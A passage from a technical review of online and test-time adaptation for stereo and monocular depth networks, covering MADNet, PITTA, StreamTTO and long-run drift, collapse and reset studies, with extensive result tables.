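| DispNetC | Frozen, synthetic training only | 9.09% | 1.58 pixels | 16 |
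| DispNetC | Full update on every frame | 3.45% | 1.04 pixels | 5 |
| DispNetC | Frozen, tuned offline with true depths | 4.40% | 1.21 pixels | 16 |

The fall from 38.84% to 2.17% is large partly because the network's initial error was so high. It had been trained only on synthetic images, so the adaptation was also its first training on real photographs. DispNetC had the same kind of initial training but started at 9.09%, which left much less error to correct.

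Full updates gave MADNet a lower D1-all than offline tuning on 400 labelled stereo pairs, but a slightly higher end-point error. In *Continual Adaptation for Deep Stereo*, Poggi, Tonioni and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with slightly different scoring, and full updates reached a D1-all of 2.43%, compared with 2.45% for a network tuned offline. Matching offline tuning without any labels is still a strong result, because a vehicle may enter environments, such as a forest, that could not be labelled in advance.

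These averages include a warm-up period. On one residential video, full updates needed about 900 frames to match the network tuned offline, and MAD needed about 1,600. A vehicle traveling at 15 m/s and recording ten frames per second would cover about 1.35 km in that time with full updates and 2.4 km with MAD.

Results were therefore much weaker on the campus videos, which have only 1,149 frames. Starting from the synthetic weights, full updates reduced D1-all from 51.98% to 8.91%, while MAD reduced it only to 23.40%. Offline tuning reached 6.77%. The short length may not explain the whole difference, because the campus also has many plain walls, which provide little signal for the photometric loss.

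Adapting only the end of the network worked poorly. Updating the last layer left D1-all at 38.33% on the full stream, and updating the last 13 layers reduced it to 18.84%, using about as much computation as MAD. MAD's method of choosing which level to update made little difference. Choosing at random gave 3.56% and cycling through the levels gave 3.62%, so most of the benefit came from spreading updates over the whole network.

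MADNet was also fast enough for a small robot's computer, taking 0.26 seconds per frame on a low-power Jetson TX2 board. If full updates slowed it on this board by the same factor as on the desktop processor, each frame would take about 0.7 seconds.

### Better labels and a better starting network

MAD++, the second version of the method, replaces the photometric loss with pseudo-labels from classical stereo algorithms. Some stereo cameras run semi-global matching on a built-in chip, so the labels don't have to slow the network down. On the full KITTI stream, switching to pseudo-labels lowered D1-all for one-level updates from 4.09% to 2.46%, close to the 2.28% for full updates with the same labels. On the campus videos, which Poggi and colleagues played twice, it lowered D1-all from 22.27% to 11.24%.

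Full updates with raw lidar labels gave a lower end-point error than full updates with labels from semi-global matching (0.87 pixels instead of 0.95), but more gross errors (a D1-all of 2.87% instead of 2.28%). Poggi and colleagues attribute the extra gross errors to unfiltered lidar points that were badly wrong near the edges of objects.

They also started from a MADNet tuned on labelled KITTI images. Full photometric updates lowered its D1-all from 2.45% to 1.83% but barely changed the end-point error, from 0.89 to 0.88 pixels. On the city videos alone, D1-all fell from 2.08% to 1.60% while the end-point error rose from 0.80 to 0.89 pixels. Adaptation removed some gross errors in these videos but made the average match less precise. At 40 m on the KITTI rig, the extra 0.09 pixels correspond to about 0.4 m of depth. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the photometric loss helps poor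 networks more reliably than good ones.

A second dataset, DrivingStereo, has harder weather and shorter videos. The table gives D1-all for networks first trained on synthetic data. The network in the last row had also adapted to the whole KITTI stream before running on DrivingStereo.

| Method | Rain, 1,667 frames | Dusk, 1,119 frames | Cloud, 4,950 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen MADNet | 31.4% | 39.0% | 25.4% |
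| Semi-global matching alone | 17.9% | 11.8% | 7.3% |
| MADNet, full updates on its labels | 17.3% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| The same, after adapting on KITTI | 13.0% | 7.0% | 6.6% |

On the shortest video, the classical algorithm was more accurate than the network learning from its output. A vehicle with a poor network might do better to use the classical algorithm's depth map for its first few minutes in a new place.

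Earlier adaptation on KITTI nearly halved the error at dusk, so the network had learned something it could use elsewhere. But the KITTI images were also the first real ones it had seen, and a network trained on real images from the start might gain less. On the longest video, the earlier adaptation gave no benefit in D1-all and raised the end-point error from 1.33 to 1.66 pixels.

### Why a network forgets

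Forgetting can happen because the same weights serve every environment. Let g be the gradient of the loss in the current environment and h the gradient in an earlier one. A small gradient step of size η on the current loss changes the earlier loss by about −η(g · h). If g · h is negative, the step increases the earlier loss, and nothing in the current images shows this.

Forgetting matters when a vehicle returns to earlier conditions, for example when it drives from a sunny clearing back into dark woodland. It also matters if the network loses general knowledge that it needs everywhere.

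Poggi and colleagues tested for it by adapting MADNet on KITTI, then on 6,510 stereo pairs from the indoor dataset WeanHall, and then running the network on KITTI again. The table gives D1-all on KITTI.

| Adaptation method | First run, adapting | Second run, frozen | Second run, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, photometric | 2.43% | 2.03% | 1.49% |
| One level, photometric | 4.09% | 1.34% | 2.43% |
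| Full, semi-global matching | 2.28% | 2.45% | 1.51% |
| One level, semi-global matching | 2.46% | 2.52% | 1.94% |

The error after the indoor videos was lower than on the first run or only slightly higher, and Poggi and colleagues conclude that the network did not forget. The network still worked on streets, but the comparison could miss a smaller loss of accuracy. The first-run scores include the poor predictions made during warm-up, while the second run began with adapted weights. A cleaner test would have frozen the network just before the indoor videos and scored it on KITTI at that point. The indoor stretch was also less than a sixth as long as the KITTI stream.

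The second row also shows that adapting all the time can increase error. The network had an error of 1.34% when frozen after the indoor videos, and letting it adapt again raised the error to 2.43%.

Single-camera networks probably forget more easily. Zhang, Lathuilière and colleagues point out in *Online Depth Learning against Forgetting in Monocular Videos* that these networks have no stereo baseline to constrain the geometry, so they depend more on what a particular environment looks like.

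### Protecting what the network already knows

Zhang and colleagues keep the encoder's main weights fixed and update the decoder and small adapters placed beside those weights. One kind of adapter changes a layer's output from φ(x) to φ(x) + a(x), where x is the layer's input features and a is an operation that needs little computation and treats each position separately. The adapters have 4.7 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the encoder. Removing them would restore the original encoder exactly but would not undo the changes to the decoder.

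Their method also adjusts the averages stored in the batch-normalisation layers. The new average is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the average in the current frame, and a learned rule sets α. This prevents sudden jumps but does not preserve the original average for long. If α stayed at 0.01, the original would make up less than 1% of the blend after 500 frames, or 50 seconds.

A third part of the method discourages overfitting to the current frame. The software runs the updated network again on a frame from up to five steps earlier and penalises any change from its first prediction for that frame. At ten frames per second, five steps cover about half a second of video. The penalty steadies the network's predictions over a bump, but it can't preserve their accuracy for a place the network last saw ten minutes ago. If the earlier prediction was wrong, the penalty also discourages correcting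 it.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues choose the adapters' starting values by simulating adaptation before deployment, a technique called meta-learning. They update the adapters on a stretch of synthetic video, measure the error on a later frame, and change the starting values to reduce that error. This trains the adapters to adapt easily without making depth predictions worse on the next frames.

*Learning to Adapt for Stereo*, a 2019 paper by Tonioni, Rahnama and colleagues, applied meta-learning to the starting weights of a whole stereo network. Poggi and colleagues tried this with MADNet and found the more exact versions unstable, but a simplified version lowered D1-all on the KITTI stream from 2.76% to 2.60%. Keeping ordinary starting weights and taking labels from semi-global matching lowered it to 2.23%, so improving the loss helped more in this test than improving the starting weights.

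To limit forgetting, replay mixes stored frames into each update. Kuznietsov, Proesmans and Van Gool used it for single-camera depth in CoMoDA (2021), as did Vödisch and colleagues in CoDEPS (2023), which also labels the objects in the image. In the notation above, the update now follows g + h, which changes the earlier loss by about −η(g · h + |h|²). The |h|² term always lowers the earlier loss and can outweigh g · h when the two gradients conflict. But replay protects only the loss on the stored frames. If that loss is photometric, it can fall while the depth gets worse, on old frames as well as new ones.

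### One camera and no measured depths

In Sung and colleagues' tests, CoMoDA made depth estimates much worse. They started with Monodepth2 trained on KITTI and adapted it to Waymo, another driving dataset. AbsRel was 0.219 for the frozen model, 0.543 with CoMoDA, and 0.199 with their own method, PITTA.

PITTA avoids the problem of wrong camera motion by not using motion. Its first loss uses a separate network to find objects that can move, such as cars and people. PITTA smooths the predicted depth of each object and penalises the difference between the original and smoothed depths. The second loss penalises mismatches between edges in the image and edges in the depth map. PITTA updates only the scale and shift parameters in the encoder's batch-normalisation layers.

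| Test | Frozen Monodepth2, AbsRel | PITTA, AbsRel |
|---|---|---|
| DrivingStereo, fog | 0.143 | 0.127 |
| DrivingStereo, rain | 0.245 | 0.195 |
| DrivingStereo, four kinds of weather in turn | 0.181 | 0.171 |
| Waymo | 0.219 | 0.199 |

The gain was smallest when the weather changed along the way, although changing conditions are the main reason to adapt continuously. Sung and colleagues also show that the weight given to the edge loss strongly affects the result on Waymo. They chose that weight using true depths from Waymo itself, so the last row may overstate the method's performance.

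The comparison with CoMoDA provides little evidence about replay. To compare all the methods under the same conditions, Sung and colleagues adapted the competitors to use PITTA's first loss, which was not designed for them. CoMoDA probably scored poorly because it updates the whole network with this loss. PITTA itself failed when it updated more than the batch-normalisation layers. Including a fifth of the encoder's convolutional layers raised its AbsRel on Waymo from 0.199 to 0.828.

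That failure isn't surprising, because neither of PITTA's losses uses measured distances. Halving every depth in the map halves the first loss, even if the halved depths are wrong. The second loss treats strong edges in the image as jumps in depth, but a painted road marking has strong edges on a flat surface. Updating very few weights limits how far the network can adapt to such errors.

PITTA also brought little benefit to more accurate networks. On the mixed-weather sequence, AbsRel fell from 0.207 to 0.170 for SGDepth, the least accurate of the five other networks tested. AbsRel stayed at 0.150 for MonoViT, the most accurate, and rose from 0.164 to 0.169 for HR-Depth. For the foundation model Depth Anything V2, AbsRel rose from 0.194 to 0.198 and RMSE from 11.2 m to 12.6 m.

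### Learning from the vehicle's own motion tracking

Many robots already run visual odometry, which works out a camera's movement by following points from image to image. Ji, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *An Online Adaptation Method for Robust Depth Estimation and Visual Odometry*, use those points to teach the depth network:

1. The network predicts depth, which the odometry program uses to place new points on its map.
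2. The program tracks the points and estimates the camera's motion.
3. The software calculates the depth of matched points from two views, by triangulation.
4. It divides the image into a grid of small cells and gives each kind of object in a cell the average depth of the points found there. If there are none, it uses the nearest five points on the same kind of object.
5. The network learns from these filled-in depths and from the photometric loss, while a mask reduces the influence of moving objects.

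Ji and colleagues update only small low-rank additions to each layer, which make up about 5% of the parameters. They chose this approach over replay because old experiences can conflict with the current task and slow learning. The additions reduced the error by about as much as fine-tuning the whole network, and they converged within about 200 steps instead of more than 300.

The table gives AbsRel for two networks trained on DDAD's street scenes and tested elsewhere. The last column gives AbsRel for the same networks when trained on the test dataset.

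| Network and test | Before adapting | After adapting | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian et al., KITTI | 0.223 | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| SC-DepthV3, KITTI | 0.254 | 0.196 | 0.092 |
| Bian et al., TUM (indoors) | 0.399 | 0.323 | 0.205 |
| SC-DepthV3, TUM (indoors) | 0.421 | 0.320 | 0.172 |

Unlike PITTA, the method also improved Depth Anything V2. On three indoor videos, AbsRel fell from 0.200 to 0.185, 0.173 to 0.125 and 0.204 to 0.177. Tracked points provide geometric evidence about the scene, which probably explains why even a good network could learn from them.

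The average scores don't reflect two weaknesses. SC-DepthV3's AbsRel on KITTI fell by 23%, but the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth rose only from 65.3% to 66.3%, so adaptation mainly reduced large errors. The researchers also found that the network's scale varied greatly between neighbouring frames while it was learning, but the scores don't capture this because the depth maps were rescaled first. Their odometry still works because its final calculation cancels out the scale, but calculating braking distances requires the correct scale.

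The fourth step would be error-prone in forests. If one cell contains a trunk 5 m away and foliage 25 m away, and the software labels both as vegetation, it could assign both a depth of 15 m. Ji and colleagues show that the filled-in depths have large errors when the labels are wrong or there are too few tracked points, although they say this was rare on KITTI and TUM. The odometry also starts from the network's depths, and the network then learns from the odometry, which creates a feedback loop.

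The software stops learning once the loss has levelled off, but not before 300 steps. Each step takes 432 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so learning lasts at least 130 seconds. Stopping limits the number of bad updates, but the vehicle's model is then frozen again, and Ji and colleagues give no rule for restarting learning when the scene changes.

### Two updates per frame with lidar

In *StreamTTO*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) carry weights forward in a system that has true distances to learn from on every frame. They built one version on VGGT and another on MoGe-2.

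StreamTTO freezes the encoder and updates the whole decoder. Before deployment, Seo and colleagues added or retrained layers that let the encoder combine features from the current frame and the previous five. Because the encoder is then frozen, the software can compute each frame's features once and store them. An update needs only the decoder, and processing a frame takes about 7 trillion calculations, compared with 150 trillion when the encoder adapts instead.

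For each new frame, the software

1. computes and stores the features, and drops the oldest frame so that three remain in the window;
2. predicts depth for all three frames and finds the scale and shift that best fit each one's lidar points;
3. updates the decoder to reduce the remaining errors, with the current frame counting twice as much as each older one;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 once, then predicts the current frame's depth.

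Seo and colleagues' software makes 20 updates on the first frame of a video, then keeps both the weights and the optimiser state for later frames. Unlike Tonioni and colleagues, Seo and colleagues score each frame after updating on it, but they exclude the pixels the software used as input.

The table compares the RMSE, in metres, from carrying the weights forward with that from restoring them before every frame. Both tests used the VGGT version with a three-frame window on the same 20-minute recording. Fitting only scale and shift, without updating the weights, gave 1.51 m.

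| Updates per frame | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights restored before each frame | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Weights carried forward | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.25 |

The main benefit of carrying the weights forward is speed: two updates give about the same accuracy as 20 updates when the weights are restored. With each method's best window and number of updates, the two were practically equal, at 0.86 m.

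Too many updates cause overfitting, which happens faster when the weights carry over. In a closely related test, going from 2 to 20 updates per frame reduced the error at the measured pixels from 0.82 m to 0.26 m but raised it elsewhere from 0.87 m to 0.98 m. With a two-frame window and 40 updates, the error reached 1.83 m, worse than with no updates. The fit to the lidar improved steadily, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

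Carrying weights forward helped other methods less. When Seo and colleagues added it to two of them, RMSE on five public datasets fell by an average of 2.5% for TestPromptDC and 5.7% for CAPA. Both methods already take many steps, so they benefit less from a better starting point.

### Long recordings and a frozen rival

Most depth datasets consist of short clips, so Seo and colleagues recorded their own, called MS-Depth. It has 120 recordings of about 20 minutes each, made with a handheld camera and lidar. The 13 test recordings pass between indoor and outdoor spaces without a break, and nine also go underground. The researchers used one test recording to choose their settings and the other 12 for the results below. Every method that needs sparse depth, including the frozen OMNI-DC, received the same eight lines of lidar points. All errors are RMSE in metres.

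| Method | Underground | Indoors | Outdoors, day | Outdoors, night | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen MoGe-2 version, scale and shift | 1.51 | 1.94 | 2.74 | 2.79 | 70 |
| OMNI-DC, frozen | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.49 | 1.36 | 18 |
| TestPromptDC, each image | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| CAPA, offline | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.7 |
| StreamTTO with VGGT | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 16 |
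| StreamTTO with MoGe-2 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 26 |

StreamTTO with MoGe-2 had the lowest RMSE everywhere and ran about 60 times as fast as Marigold-DC, which took over two seconds per frame. The underlying network doesn't explain the whole lead, because when Seo and colleagues ran TestPromptDC on the same modified MoGe-2, its daytime outdoor error was 1.78 m, compared with 1.00 m for StreamTTO. However, they had tuned StreamTTO on a recording from the same sensors and left the other methods at their published settings. The speeds were measured on a data-centre processor that few vehicles could carry.

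The frozen model OMNI-DC compares much better with StreamTTO on MAE, which gives less weight to large errors than RMSE does. OMNI-DC had a lower MAE than the VGGT version of StreamTTO in all four MS-Depth conditions, and a slightly lower MAE than the MoGe-2 version underground.

On the public indoor datasets, where the methods received a tenth of all valid depths, OMNI-DC had the lowest MAE on all three:

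| Dataset | OMNI-DC, MAE | StreamTTO with MoGe-2, MAE | OMNI-DC, RMSE | StreamTTO with MoGe-2, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | 1.5 cm | 1.6 cm | 7.0 cm | 4.3 cm |
| NYUv2 Raw | 1.5 cm | 1.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 3.2 cm |
| TUM | 1.1 cm | 2.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 5.9 cm |
| KITTI | 42 cm | 28 cm | 136 cm | 78 cm |
| DDAD | 180 cm | 171 cm | 764 cm | 529 cm |

On TUM, the frozen model beat both versions of StreamTTO on RMSE as well. Adaptation helped most clearly outdoors and with the largest errors, which matter most to a vehicle. A network trained to use measured points needed little adaptation when many of them covered a small room. However, the clips from KITTI and the indoor datasets have only 110 frames each, and those from DDAD last no more than ten seconds, so StreamTTO had little time to benefit from earlier frames.

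### What happens after a scene change

Seo and colleagues cut 51 clips from the test recordings, each covering a move between indoor, outdoor and underground spaces, and measured the error over the first ten seconds after the move. They compared two updates on a three-frame window with six updates on the current frame alone, which takes the same amount of computing in the decoder. The window gave a lower average error in all six kinds of move, and the overall average was 1.13 m with the window and 1.21 m with the current frame alone. Using the older frames worked better than making more updates on the newest one, even just after a move, when the older frames may still show the previous place.

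An appendix reports a test of whether a long history of adaptation makes the change harder for the network to handle. In one version, the network had adapted since the start of the recording. In the other, the software restored the source weights about four seconds before the change, then made 20 updates to adapt the network again.

| Time after the change | Adapted since the start | Restarted four seconds before |
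|---|---|---|
| First second | 1.24 m | 1.26 m |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 1.10 m | 1.16 m |
| 3 to 10 seconds | 1.07 m | 1.11 m |

The longer history of adaptation helped slightly, so the older updates did no harm on average. Because both networks started in the new place with weights fitted to the old one, the test does not show whether restoring the source weights at that point would have been better.

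Over the full recordings, continuous adaptation had an RMSE of 1.09 m. Resetting the weights every 250 frames gave 1.19 m, or 1.11 m with 20 extra updates after each reset. After the fifteenth minute, continuous adaptation still had a slightly lower error than the better reset version (1.11 m versus 1.14 m), so there was no sign of errors building up in that time.

Seo and colleagues suggest using MS-Depth to study whether errors from earlier updates persist after a scene change, and how a network recovers when it returns to a familiar kind of place, but they don't report either measurement. Averages over 51 clips or 12 recordings could easily hide a few seconds in which an old correction placed a wall or a tree at the wrong distance. StreamTTO also gets new lidar points on every frame, which can correct old errors in the places they cover. A network that adapts with the photometric loss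 alone has no measured distances to correct its errors.

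## Long-run and hostile-input tests: drift, collapse and when to reset

The longest depth streams in the last section had tens of thousands of frames, and continuous adaptation remained more accurate than the frozen model on most of them. Researchers have tested adaptation on millions of images with image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture, and most methods eventually became less accurate than the frozen classifier. The usual cause is drift, the gradual build-up of errors in repeatedly updated weights. Its end state is collapse, in which the network's outputs barely depend on the input.

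### How an error feeds itself

Without labels, a classifier usually adapts by learning from its own answers. Tent, a common method, lowers the entropy of the network's predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the network assigns 60% to "dog" and 40% to "wolf" for an image of a wolf. The entropy is 0.67, but it would be 0.33 if the network assigned 90% to "dog", so an update that lowers the entropy makes the wrong answer more likely. The network then assigns a slightly higher probability to "dog" for the next wolf, and the next update adds to the error. Entropy is zero if the network assigns 100% to "dog" for every image, so this loss can't prevent collapse.

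Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write each update as

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + dₙ + εₙ

where d is the step that true labels would have produced and ε is the error that wrong answers add. If these errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and 10,000 of them would add up to about 100 times a typical one. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to 10,000 times a typical one. Feedback is worse still, because each error makes later errors larger. If every update enlarged the existing error by 0.1%, for example, the error would be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 updates and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000. A method could therefore look stable in a short test and fail in a long one.

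The loop is weaker when a depth network learns from the photometric loss, because this loss compares the rebuilt view with a real image instead of with the network's own output. But past errors still affect later updates. In the earlier example of the post, updates could leave the network at a disparity from which it can't reach the correct one. A depth network and a pose network can also drift together, because the photometric loss doesn't detect an error in scale that they share. The loop is most direct when a network learns from odometry based on its own depths, as in the method of Ji and colleagues. Labels from semi-global matching don't create a loop, because the algorithm's rules never change.

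### Millions of images

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how adaptation holds up over time on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. They damaged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, with two effects at a time, such as fog and blur. One effect slowly faded while the other grew, and then a new effect came in. They chose the strengths to keep the frozen model's accuracy roughly constant, at 34%, 17% or 2% for easy, medium and hard streams, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had got worse, not that the images had got harder. There were 27 streams, with three speeds of change and three orders of effects at each difficulty.

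The software updated the network once per batch of 64 images, or about 117,000 times per stream. A vehicle that updated its network every frame, at ten frames a second, would make that many updates in three and a quarter hours. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch-normalisation statistics for each batch, no learning | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
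| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, CoTTA and three other methods did worse than the frozen model at all three levels, even though CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of its weights to their source values at every update. ETA, which lowers entropy only on confident and varied predictions, did worse at two levels. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights, did not do worse than the frozen model with this network. With a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model and 50.2% for RDumb.

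RDumb runs ETA but restores the source weights after every 1,000 updates. These resets raised accuracy on the medium streams from 1.1% to 38.9%. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics for each batch, which carries nothing over from earlier batches, also beat the frozen model at every level.

A shorter test would not have shown ETA's failure. On the usual stream of 750,000 images, or about 11,700 updates, ETA scored 43.8%, far above the frozen model's 18.0%. The KITTI stream that Tonioni and colleagues used is between the two tests in length, at about 43,000 updates.

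Press and colleagues chose the reset interval on separate kinds of image damage, using the true labels. Accuracy was 42.1% when they reset the model every 125 updates, 46.7% at every 1,000 and 46.4% at every 2,000, so resetting somewhat late lowered accuracy much less than resetting far too early. ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so resetting every 1,000 updates caused only a short stretch of poor predictions.

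Watching the size of the weights would not have given a useful warning. When Press and colleagues ran RDumb without its resets, the weights grew throughout the run, but explosively only after accuracy had collapsed.

Resetting did not always improve accuracy. On the hard streams, EATA was more accurate than RDumb with four of the nine networks tested. With one of those four, a Swin transformer, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, lower than the frozen model's 9.3%.

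### Resetting part of the network when collapse looks near

A full reset also discards anything useful the network has learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measured this loss by comparing RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with the ten batches after. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 percentage points on average, but the other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points. When accuracy dropped, the network took an average of 214 batches to recover, more than a fifth of the time between resets. At ten frames a second and one update per frame, 214 updates take 21 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels about 320 m.

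Their own method resets the network only when its predictions start to concentrate on a few classes, and usually resets only some of the layers:

1. The software averages the network's raw class scores over a batch and converts the averages into probabilities p̂.
2. It computes the concentration C = Σ p̂ log p̂, which rises towards zero as fewer classes dominate.
3. It compares C with a running average of past values, C̄, and resets if C is higher.
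4. It restores a share r₀ + λ(C − C̄) of the layers, starting from the output, where r₀ and λ are constants. A sharper rise in concentration therefore resets more of the network.

The software starts at the output because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins in the last layers. After a reset, a penalty pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions back towards their past averages.

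Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to three existing methods and ran them on the streams from *RDumb*. ROID, the strongest of the three, limits drift by continually blending in the source weights. The table gives average accuracy over the easy, medium and hard streams.

| Existing method | No added resets | Full reset every 1,000 updates | Adaptive, selective resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
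| EATA | 29.8% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| ROID | 34.3% | 35.1% | 38.8% |

Most of the benefit came on the hard streams, where ROID scored 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with adaptive ones. Fixed resets slightly lowered its accuracy on the easy and medium streams. Of the adaptive resets, 38% lowered accuracy, but the average loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches, which would be about three seconds, or 48 m, for the vehicle above.

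The timing and scope of resets both mattered. On a smaller set of streams, the full method with ROID averaged 38.3%. Replacing the adaptive timing with a reset every 20,000 updates reduced this average to 35.9%, and resetting every layer each time reduced it to 35.4%. Removing any one of the other parts lowered it by only about half a percentage point.

Late resets did more harm than false alarms. When Lim and colleagues made the trigger more sensitive, accuracy improved, even though the trigger sometimes reset a network that was adapting correctly. Delaying each reset let corrupted weights into the averages of past weights that the penalty relies on. In a test that repeated four kinds of damage 20 times, the longer delay they tried lowered ETA's average accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%. A vehicle that rolls back to a recent snapshot instead of the source weights could likewise restore corrupted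 weights.

Some of the older results depend on the set-up. Lim and colleagues reran EATA on the hard streams and measured 0.8%, below the frozen model's 1.3%. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% for EATA.

### A teacher that never changes

Another way to weaken the loop is to keep the network that supplies the labels fixed. Many adaptation methods instead update it slowly. They keep two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the labels. After each update, the teacher's weights become β times their old values plus (1 − β) times the student's, usually with β = 0.999. This averaging smooths out sudden errors but doesn't remove lasting ones. After n updates, the original teacher's weights make up βⁿ of the average. With β = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000.

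Sójka and colleagues compared this moving teacher with one that stays fixed at its source weights. The student can still learn from a fixed teacher because the two networks receive differently altered versions of each image. The table shows accuracy on damaged ImageNet photographs for two losses, one that makes the student's answers match the teacher's and one that makes their internal features match. The frozen model scored 18.0%.

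| Loss | Teacher | One pass through the test | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | Moving | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Matching answers | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Matching features | Moving | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Matching features | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% |

They then tried both teachers in four published methods, on five long streams and with two batch sizes. With moving teachers, 21 of the 40 runs averaged at least one point below the frozen model, compared with three with fixed teachers, all using the smaller batches. A slower-moving teacher, with β = 0.9999, beat the fixed one over 20 passes but fell below it over 100.

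A fixed teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. Over 20 passes through damaged ImageNet photographs, using one cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, removing much of the method's gain.

Sójka and colleagues criticise RDumb because its accuracy drops sharply after each reset and because someone has to choose the reset interval. In their tests with batches of 64, however, RDumb had the highest average accuracy over the five streams, 53.3%, against 50.4% for the best method with a fixed teacher. With batches of ten, RDumb scored 46.2% and the best fixed-teacher method 48.8%. For a vehicle, a few seconds of bad predictions after a reset could matter more than a slightly better average.

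Their test closest to depth estimation used simulated driving scenes that changed from day to night, repeated 20 times. The network labelled every pixel by object type, and CoTTA updated the network after each image. On the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, the frozen model scored 58.4, CoTTA 50.9 and CoTTA with a fixed teacher 60.8. With its moving teacher and a learning rate a hundred times smaller, CoTTA scored 61.5, so smaller updates prevented the damage about as well as a fixed teacher.

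### What carries over to depth

These long-run results all come from classification, of pixels in the driving test and of whole images in the others. A depth network has no classes to collapse into, so Lim and colleagues' trigger can't be applied directly. The accuracy figures and the 1,000-update interval don't transfer either, because a vehicle typically adapts to one frame at a time, neighbouring frames look alike, and the photometric loss or lidar supplies evidence from outside the network.

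The risk of errors persisting in the weights carries over to depth networks, as does the danger of relying on short tests. A depth network might collapse by predicting the same typical road layout for every frame, or by shrinking all depths together, which lowers one of PITTA's losses.

Sójka and colleagues also measured a warning sign that needs neither classes nor labels. They ran 150 fixed images through the adapting network's encoder every 50 batches and computed the effective rank of the resulting features, roughly the number of independent patterns in them:

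effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of the total, and each singular value measures the strength of one pattern. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4, but if one has 97% of the total strength, the effective rank is only about 1.2. In four of the six failures examined at batch size 64, the effective rank fell sharply, for instance by half. Software could also compute the effective rank for a depth encoder, but this might not reveal an error that scales every depth equally.

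Classical stereo already gives depth networks something like a fixed teacher. This may help explain why the pseudo-labels in MAD++ worked so well over long streams, though they were also more accurate than the photometric signal in many places.

Depth experiments have given conflicting results on whether to carry weights forward. Seo and colleagues found that continuous adaptation with lidar was slightly better than periodic resets over 20 minutes. Upadhyay (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3)*, found the opposite with a single camera and no measured depths. He adapted Monodepth2, trained on KITTI, to simulated streets at night, in fog and in rain. He fitted the network at every frame, or at every 2nd, 5th, 10th or 20th frame, and used the fitted weights until the next fit.

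More frequent fitting kept improving the depth maps when each fit started from the source weights. When each fit instead continued from the previous one, accuracy improved at first but got worse once the fits became frequent, which Upadhyay attributes to overfitting. The two studies suggest that regular lidar measurements make it safer to keep the weights between fits, but they differ in sensors, losses and the amount of fitting, so they don't establish a general interval for resets.

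Upadhyay also shows that specialised weights can perform much worse when conditions change back. Training Monodepth2 further on the simulated night scenes lowered its AbsRel there from 0.322 to 0.263 but raised it on KITTI from 0.115 to 0.462. *Towards Continual, Online, Self-Supervised Depth* (2021) warns that online adaptation makes a network forget what it learned earlier. A reset restores the source-trained weights, while the replay described earlier can also protect what the network learns during adaptation.

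### Deciding whether to update

A vehicle can also limit drift by making fewer updates. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Faster Self-adaptive Deep Stereo* (2020), added a gate called Adapt-or-Hold to MADNet. The gate is a tiny network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, that receives the photometric losses of the last ten frames and chooses whether to update the stereo network. They trained it in advance by trial and error to maximise the reward

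R = exp(−L) + 0.02T

where L is the photometric loss and T is −1 for an update and +1 for holding the weights. Holding therefore earns 0.04 more per frame. Because the training also counts future rewards, an update can still pay if it lowers the loss a little for many frames.

The main test used one 2,500-frame KITTI video of a residential area. Every adaptive version in the table learned from both the photometric loss and ELAS, a fast classical stereo algorithm.

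| When the software updates MADNet | D1-all | End-point error | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, synthetic training only | 47.82% | 12.46 pixels | 39 |
| Every frame | 4.70% | 1.24 pixels | 14 |
| First 250 frames only | 5.94% | 1.29 pixels | 31 |
| Every tenth frame | 4.70% | 1.23 pixels | 30 |
| When the gate chooses, about 10% of frames | 4.51% | 1.19 pixels | 29 |

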